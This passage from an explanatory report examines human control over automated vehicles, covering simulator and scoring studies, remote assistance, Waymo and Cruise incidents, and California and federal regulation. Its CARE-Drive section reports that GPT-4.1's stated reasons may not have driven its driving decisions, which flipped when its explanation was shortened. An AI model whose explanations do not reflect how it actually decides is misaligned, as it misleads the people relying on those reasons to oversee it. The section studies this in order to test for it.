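One possible explanation is complacency, since people who feel in control may relax and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control had both the faster reactions and the higher ratings. But their statistical model adjusted for the mode, so complacency could still explain differences between trials in the same mode. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel they have done more. The result may also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour.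 If none of these links existed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result this strong (*p* = 0.014).

Only one of the 15 predictions held: drivers felt less understood when they and the car pushed the wheel in opposite directions. This finding is statistically stronger (*p* = 0.001) but more awkward for the theory of meaningful control. The car followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, regardless of what the driver wanted, so it failed the tracking standard completely. Yet drivers could still feel that it understood their intentions if the wheel offered little resistance, which means a manufacturer could improve drivers' ratings of how well the car understood them by softening the steering.

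Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes. The researchers had told the volunteers that they must intervene, and people seem to have accepted this even though the car kept steering at motorcyclists. George and colleagues connect this with the concern that drivers take the blame for crashes they could not have avoided. The rating shows that a driver knows what others expect of her, but not whether she could do it. The researchers say that feeling in control does not prove that the conditions for meaningful control are met.

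The experiment is better evidence about how to design such tests than about which mode is safer. The participants were few and young, they could not be hurt in a simulated crash, and the researchers deliberately used simple versions of both modes, without alerts. The experiment also tested only situations in which the person was right and the car was wrong. On a real road, the car may have detected a motorcycle in the driver's blind spot, and a design that makes it easy to overpower the steering would then be dangerous.

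### Scoring a planned path against several people's reasons

Feelings do not come into the approach taken by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. They score the paths a car could take by how well each one serves the people affected. Their example is close to the case put to the 18 specialists in automated driving, with a car stuck behind a cyclist at double solid lines. The method has six steps:

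1. List the people and their reasons. In the example, a policymaker wants the car to obey the rules, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants enough room and no car close behind her for long.
2. Score each reason from 0 to 1 at every moment along the path. The driver's score is 1 until his patience runs out and then falls as *e* to the power of −0.2 times the number of extra seconds. Five seconds past that point, it is 0.37.
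3. Average each score over the whole path.
4. If a person has several reasons, combine them using weights for how much each matters to that person. (In the example, everybody has one.)
5. Combine the people's scores using weights for how much each person counts. These weights add up to 1.
6. Multiply the result by a *balance factor*, which is 1 if everybody counts equally, lower if they do not, and 0 if anybody's weight is 0.

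The following scores are invented to show how the last steps work.

| | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake with a wide gap | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

In the same road situation, overtaking wins if the weights are equal, but staying behind wins if the policymaker's weight is three times that of each of the others.

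Applying the balance factor, about 0.40 for these weights, to the totals in the last column gives final scores of 0.29 for overtaking and 0.31 for staying behind. (Suryana and colleagues give a factor of 0.487 for the same degree of imbalance, but that figure does not follow from their formula.) Because the factor lowers both scores by the same proportion, it cannot change which path scores higher for a given set of weights. It can therefore warn that the weights are lopsided, but it does not protect the cyclist.

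Suryana and colleagues used a simulation to compare staying behind the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap aligned best with everybody's reasons, even though it was illegal, and staying behind aligned worst. The researchers say that their framework does not endorse breaking the law and only shows the tension between the reasons.

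The result also points to a weakness in the formula, which adds people's scores together, so time saved for the driver can make up for danger to the cyclist. Averaging over time makes this worse. If the car passes close enough to risk killing the cyclist for half a second of a 10-second path, and her score is near 0 for that half second and 1 otherwise, her average is still about 0.95. A designer could avoid this by rejecting any path on which her score ever falls below a minimum before comparing the rest.

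The method's strength is that it makes such choices visible. An inspector could see which weights a manufacturer had used, or infer from the chosen path which weights would favour it, without access to the car's software. Suryana and colleagues map the winning path for every combination of weights and find that small changes in the weights can abruptly change it. They acknowledge that they have no principle for setting the weights, and that a police officer might regard the double line as a strict limit, whereas their formula treats compliance as a matter of degree.

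### Changing the reasons given to an AI model

That method needs a list of paths to score. Some developers are instead experimenting with *vision-language models*, which take in images and text and answer in words. Such a model can recommend a manoeuvre and explain it sensibly, but the reasons it gives may not have influenced the recommendation. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether changing the reasons in the instructions changed the models' decisions, rather than relying on the models' explanations.

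The researchers showed three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a simulated view of the same kind of scene, gave them the speeds and distances, and asked whether to overtake or stay behind. In some runs, the instructions also included the 13 kinds of reason from the expert interviews, with avoiding physical harm always first. Most of those experts had recommended overtaking when the road was clear, so the researchers used that as the reference answer. They ran each combination 30 times because a model can give different answers to the same question.

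| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Human reasons, worked through step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Human reasons, with each option explored separately | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The figures are the number of runs out of 30 in which the model chose to overtake. Without the reasons, every model stayed behind every time. With them, the largest model overtook in at least 20 runs. The reasons did not change the smallest model's choice unless it also had instructions on how to reason.

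Since the researchers controlled the instructions, it is fair to conclude that adding the reasons changed the decisions. But they added or removed all 13 together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. A model might also have treated a long passage about weighing rules against comfort as a hint to break the rule. To rule this out, researchers could remove one reason at a time, reverse the order of priority, or add an equally long passage that gives no reason to overtake.

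In the second stage, Suryana and colleagues added an oncoming car and kept the largest model, the 13 reasons and the instruction to explore each option. They varied five details and tested all 120 combinations, again running each one 30 times.

| Change in the instructions | Effect on the odds of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds from collision instead of 1.7 | About 20 times higher |
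| Another vehicle waiting behind | 3.8 times higher |
| Passenger in a hurry | 58 per cent lower |
| Longer time spent behind the cyclist (up to 24 seconds instead of 12) | No clear effect |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | About 98 per cent lower |

The first result is desirable. The passenger's hurry had the opposite effect to what the researchers expected, but whether this was a mistake is debatable. A passenger's hurry is a poor reason to cross a double line when a car is coming, and the experts gave their reference answer for a clear road. Without an agreed answer for each combination, the test can show that a reason has an effect, but often not whether that effect is right.

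The last and most troubling result is that limiting the length of the model's explanation changed how often it overtook. With the oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, no vehicle behind and no mention of a hurry, the model overtook in 28 of 30 runs when it could explain itself at any length, and in none when it had to be brief. On a clear road, brevity instead raised the number from 23 to 29. Nobody on the road would want a different manoeuvre because the explanation was shorter or longer. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow had a similar fault, because its answer also depended on something its users did not care about.

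The model may decide worse when it answers briefly because it has less room to reason, but a car has to decide in limited time. The unrestricted answers took about 17 to 20 seconds and the brief ones 4 to 6. The researchers used brief answers when they connected the model to a simulated car, which overtook the cyclist when the road was clear and stayed behind when a car was coming. The delay is tolerable there because the car can wait behind the cyclist, but the model would be too slow to help the car brake for the stopped van on the motorway.

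Suryana and colleagues also chose the version of the instructions that produced the closest agreement with the experts, so some of the agreement they report comes from that choice. They left out newer models because of cost and access. Newer models may be faster or less sensitive to wording, and the same test would show whether they are.

### Who chooses the reasons and the weights

Suryana's 2026 Delft dissertation calls for identifying the relevant people and quantifying their reasons, and researchers have made more progress on quantifying the reasons. The path formula turns reasons into numbers, and *CARE-Drive* can detect when a model's decisions do not respond to those reasons. But the researchers chose the policymaker, driver and cyclist themselves and wrote the functions that represent them. Experts supplied both the 13 reasons and the answer that counted as correct. A model that passes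 has shown that it can agree with those experts, but not that it responds to the cyclist.

Both software tests also rely on one kind of scene, adapted from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. Neither shows that a car now on sale meets the tracking condition, and neither tests tracing.

For a fairer test of tracking, researchers could recruit cyclists, passengers, residents and police officers as well as engineers, and have them rank the possible manoeuvres in a range of scenes before seeing what any car did. If the rankings differed, researchers could publish the weights that put each manoeuvre first and let legislators choose between them. To test tracing, they could show drivers and engineers recorded situations, ask each person what the car will do next and compare the answers with what it did. McGee would have answered that Autopilot stops for a parked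 car, and Tesla could have learned of his mistake before he reached the junction.

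## Human control over cars without a driver

Nobody on board a driverless taxi has to be able to intervene, so on the direct-control view nobody controls it at any point in the trip. People elsewhere still influence what it does, but most of them act long before a hazard appears or well after it has passed.

### Six forms of control

The time scales below are approximate.

| Form of control | Who exercises it | When it works |
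|---|---|---|
| Limits on where and when cars run | Companies and regulators | They usually set limits weeks or months ahead, but can close an area within minutes |
| Driving rules in software | Engineers | They write the rules months ahead, and the car applies them in a fraction of a second |
| The car's own emergency stop | Engineers, through the software | The car can brake in a fraction of a second, but may need minutes to find a safe place to park |
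| Remote assistance | Staff in an operations centre | Seconds after the car requests help |
| Recall of faulty software | Companies, often under pressure from regulators | Weeks or months after the first failure |
| Suspension of a permit | Regulators | Days or weeks after a serious failure |

If a driverless car rounds the bend when the van is stopped 150 metres ahead, only the car's driving rules and emergency stop can work in time. A limit on operation might have helped earlier by keeping the car off that motorway or making it drive more slowly. Remote staff, recalls and suspensions can affect only what happens afterwards.

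In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a student on foot, who had minor injuries, according to the NTSB. After the crash, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) to the US Senate describes how Waymo, where he is chief safety officer, decides on its cars' limits and software. The company evaluates its system in 12 ways, including simulation and driving on closed courses. The head of each evaluation compares the results with set criteria, and a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation. The final decision belongs to a board of three people: Peña, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives. Waymo requires this review before it updates software, enlarges a fleet or enters new territory.

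This is control in advance, and it partly meets the tracing condition because three identifiable people have to understand what the cars can do before they approve them. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a similar "control-by-design" in American weapons policy, which relies on thorough testing before anyone uses the weapon. But Waymo sets its own criteria. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that the company follows industry standards for building a safety argument, but this doesn't show that the argument is right.

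### Advice from a distance

A *remote driver* steers and brakes a car over a data connection while watching video from its cameras. A *remote assistant* gives information or advice while the car's own system keeps driving. Interiano says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) that assistants for Aurora's driverless lorries can only advise. If no assistant responds, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

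Aurora was one of seven companies that Senator Edward Markey questioned about their remote staff in February 2026. Waymo's reply to the senator describes the following procedure:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question.
2. Software assigns the question to an assistant with the right training.
3. The assistant answers it or suggests a path.
4. The car's system decides whether to use the advice.

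The car drives itself throughout and usually resolves the question before the assistant answers. When an assistant does answer, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo says these requests are not meant to help avoid collisions.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously. Since the fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, there is at most about 1 minute and 46 seconds of staff time per ride, including time spent waiting for questions. The system therefore does nearly all of the driving without human help, but a few seconds of advice can determine what a car does at a difficult junction. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive such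 help.

Peña's written testimony does not mention the remote staff. When senators asked about them at the hearing on 4 February, Waymo confirmed that some work in the Philippines and said that they do not drive the cars, the Asian Journal reported. Waymo wrote to Markey on 17 February that about half of the remote staff are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies.

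Delay rules out both kinds of remote help in a sudden emergency. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. The picture has to reach the remote driver and the command has to return to the car, so the round trip adds about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. On the motorway, the car has to start braking for the van within 2.4 seconds. A remote driver who reacted in 2.25 seconds, the average for urgent takeovers, would take 2.55 or 2.75 seconds in total, which is too late in both cases.

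Even this assumes that the remote driver was already watching that car. A remote assistant would first have to receive a question from the car, which would not send one if it had misclassified the van as open road.

Remote staff also see only what the cameras transmit and cannot feel the car skid or slow down. An assistant who joins in the middle of an event may not know what happened ten seconds earlier, and the picture may already be out of date.

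Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. The office wants legislation to set standards for delay and staff qualifications. The case for a strict limit is weaker for remote assistance, because a car that has stopped to wait for advice can usually wait another quarter of a second.

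Remote driving is more practical at very low speeds. During a half-second delay, a car travels 17 metres at 120 kilometres per hour, but only 2.2 metres at 10 miles per hour and 45 centimetres at 2 miles per hour. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, starting from a standstill. Waymo has a tool for prompting a car that has stopped on a fast road to move on to the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, though as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Such tools can move a stranded car but would not help it avoid the van.

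### A school bus in Austin

A remote assistant can also make a car behave worse than it would have alone. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. Texas law requires other vehicles to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

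Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or received delayed information because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely. Waymo says its staff without American licences work abroad, and this assistant was in Michigan. The bus was showing its signals both when the car stopped and when it left, so a slightly delayed picture should have shown them too. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

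Companies say their cars will reject unsafe advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, and Waymo describes one that waited for a cyclist to clear the path an assistant had proposed. This safeguard is probably weakest when the advice is about a fact the car cannot determine itself. The car in Austin sent its question because its software was uncertain about the bus, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

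The incident also raised doubts about a recall. A news report had shown a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and Waymo notified it on 10 December of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars.

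The recall came 79 days after the Atlanta incident. By then, Texas officials had reported at least 19 similar incidents since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Updating a whole fleet at once helps only if the correction works, and incidents continued after the recall. The Austin incident happened a month later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March.

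### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. The latest peer-reviewed study behind its published figures, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. The human crash rates used for comparison come from police reports and mileage data for vehicles of the same type, on the same kinds of road and in the same places.

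Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Those that caused an injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99), and those that set off an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell. The researchers divided crashes into 11 types and found no significant increase in any of them.

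Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles of driving, up to June 2026. The newer figures have not themselves been peer-reviewed. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo reports.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
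| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even with only three crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is roughly 85 to 99 per cent, assuming the human figure is exact.

Waymo's researchers carried out the study using the company's mileage data, so readers have reason to be cautious. But companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the analysis.

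*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that file reports. This does not require mileage data, but it cannot show whether crashes are more or less frequent. For example, front-to-rear collisions make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent of those expected of human drivers, yet Waymo has about half as many of these collisions per mile as expected of human drivers. Their share is larger because other types of crash have fallen further.

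Waymo compares its cars with everyone driving in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes a city would avoid by replacing average drivers. It does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate such a driver's crash rate. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Their record is therefore poor evidence of how safe they would be in snow or on country lanes.

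Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to establish their rate of deaths, and the company's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about 3.4 deaths. A fleet exactly as deadly as the national average would have one death or none over that distance about 15 per cent of the time. The national average is also a rough standard, because it includes motorways and rural roads.

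A good safety record measures outcomes and does not by itself prove human control, since a fleet's routes may seldom include the situations it handles badly. The school bus incident in Austin does not affect the figures above because there was no crash, but the car did not stop where legislators had a clear reason for wanting cars to stop.

Waymo's cars had 93 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes than expected over hundreds of millions of miles, which is strong evidence that their software generally responds to pedestrians. But this record cannot show which unusual cases the software misses, or whether anyone at the company knows about them.

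### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

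Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person. An alert human driver would have known something was wrong and checked before driving on.

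The emergency stop failed because engineers had made a rule in advance that the car should pull over after a minor collision. The rule makes sense because it clears the road, but it needed an exception for a person under the car and software that could tell when the exception applied. Without these, the car responded to the need to clear the road but not to the far stronger reason to stay still. Remote assistance could not help because the car stopped dragging the person within seconds.

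The regulators' oversight, which depended on what Cruise told them, failed next. Cruise employees met officials the day after the crash and intended to show them a video of the whole event instead of describing it. According to Quinn Emanuel, connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and the employees did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

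The rest of the fleet kept driving with the same fault during those 22 days. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. It estimated that, without the correction, a similar crash might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet could therefore drive for years with a good record before anyone discovered such a fault.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that staff had deliberately misled regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

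Employees at Cruise knew within hours what had happened and could have stopped the fleet the same night. They had the knowledge that tracing requires but seem to have lacked a proper sense of what they owed the public.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

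Three days later, Waymo said that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Its cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights on the day of the blackout, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a queue forms. Suppose 70 assistants each take 20 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 210 a minute. If the questions arrive evenly through the day, nobody waits long. But if 600 cars each send a question at the same moment, the last will wait nearly three minutes for an answer, holding up the traffic behind it.

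Remote assistance failed here because of an earlier decision. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Having a person check every doubtful case works when one car at a time meets a broken light. It fails when the same event confuses hundreds of cars, because the number of requests rises while the number of staff stays the same. Waymo's managers, who had hours to decide, could also have withdrawn the cars sooner.

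Waymo's solution was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This moves the decision from remote staff back to the software. It may improve human control, because people want cars to keep moving safely through a blackout, and more cars would do so. But it also removes a check, so somebody has to confirm beforehand that the cars treat a dead traffic light correctly.

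The two failures show how hard it is to design a safe fallback. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, but the Waymo cars should have kept going or moved out of the way, because a hundred stationary cars can block a fire engine even if each one is usually only a small danger to its own passengers.

### California's rules of 2026

On 28 April 2026, California adopted regulations that address several of these problems. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the main requirements, some of which took effect at once while others apply in stages.

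Police can now issue a *notice of noncompliance* when a driverless car commits a moving violation. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which is responsible for the car's driving much as the self-driving entity is under British law. Officers could issue these notices from 1 July 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The manufacturer must send each notice to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 in some cases. If it does not, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026).

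The notice works differently from an ordinary traffic fine. Koopman, quoted in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that what matters is what happens next. This seems right, and the notices would be most useful if the DMV could use them to spot a pattern, such as cars repeatedly passing school buses, before somebody was hurt.

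Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can temporarily bar driverless cars from an area, which is known as *geofencing*. Companies then have two minutes to tell their cars to leave. The deadline appears to apply only to the companies' instruction, so the cars may take longer to get out.

These rules would have helped only partly in the blackout. An official could have reached the company quickly and kept more cars from entering the worst areas. But a car waiting at a junction for a remote assistant's answer might have been unable to leave when ordered to. The DMV now requires companies to report when their cars become immobilised, along with system failures, hard braking and miles travelled.

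The DMV can also restrict how many cars a company runs, how fast they drive, and where and in what weather they operate. If a fault appears only in heavy rain, for example, it might keep the cars off the road in that weather. Such options may let regulators act sooner, because they do not have to shut down a whole service on early evidence. But they still need honest information from the company, as the Cruise case showed.

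### Federal plans for controls and driving behaviour

NHTSA is working on two kinds of national rules. One would remove requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 the agency proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in driverless vehicles. *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* (Chemello, 2026) describes this as ending the requirement, but in July the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, was still discussing it as a rule in preparation. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg the vehicles would have to meet the same performance requirements without the pedal.

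NHTSA may also drop the requirement for mirrors. Popa reports that Morrison questioned the need for manual controls in general, in the same week that European rules on driver-monitoring cameras took effect. Morrison says that federal standards do not require a steering wheel, although some refer to one indirectly and may need changing.

The other planned rules concern how the cars drive. NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies", the things a driverless car must be able to do, and tests to measure them. In July it had not yet proposed any, and planned to start by asking the public and the industry for comments. Morrison hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

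Such tests could check tracking without waiting for crashes. A test with a school bus could vary the lights, the stop arms and the behaviour of other traffic to show whether the car responds to the signals or copies the vehicles around it. The agency could also test what happens when a remote assistant gives the wrong answer. But a manufacturer could prepare its cars only for the scenes in a fixed set of tests, so the tests would need to vary in ways it could not predict.

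Removing the pedal would make little difference to a passenger facing a sudden hazard, but it would matter more once the car has stopped. California requires companies to give first responders access to a manual override, and Morrison has complained that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive stalled cars away. If future cars have no pedals or steering wheel, firefighters will need another quick way to move one that blocks the road.
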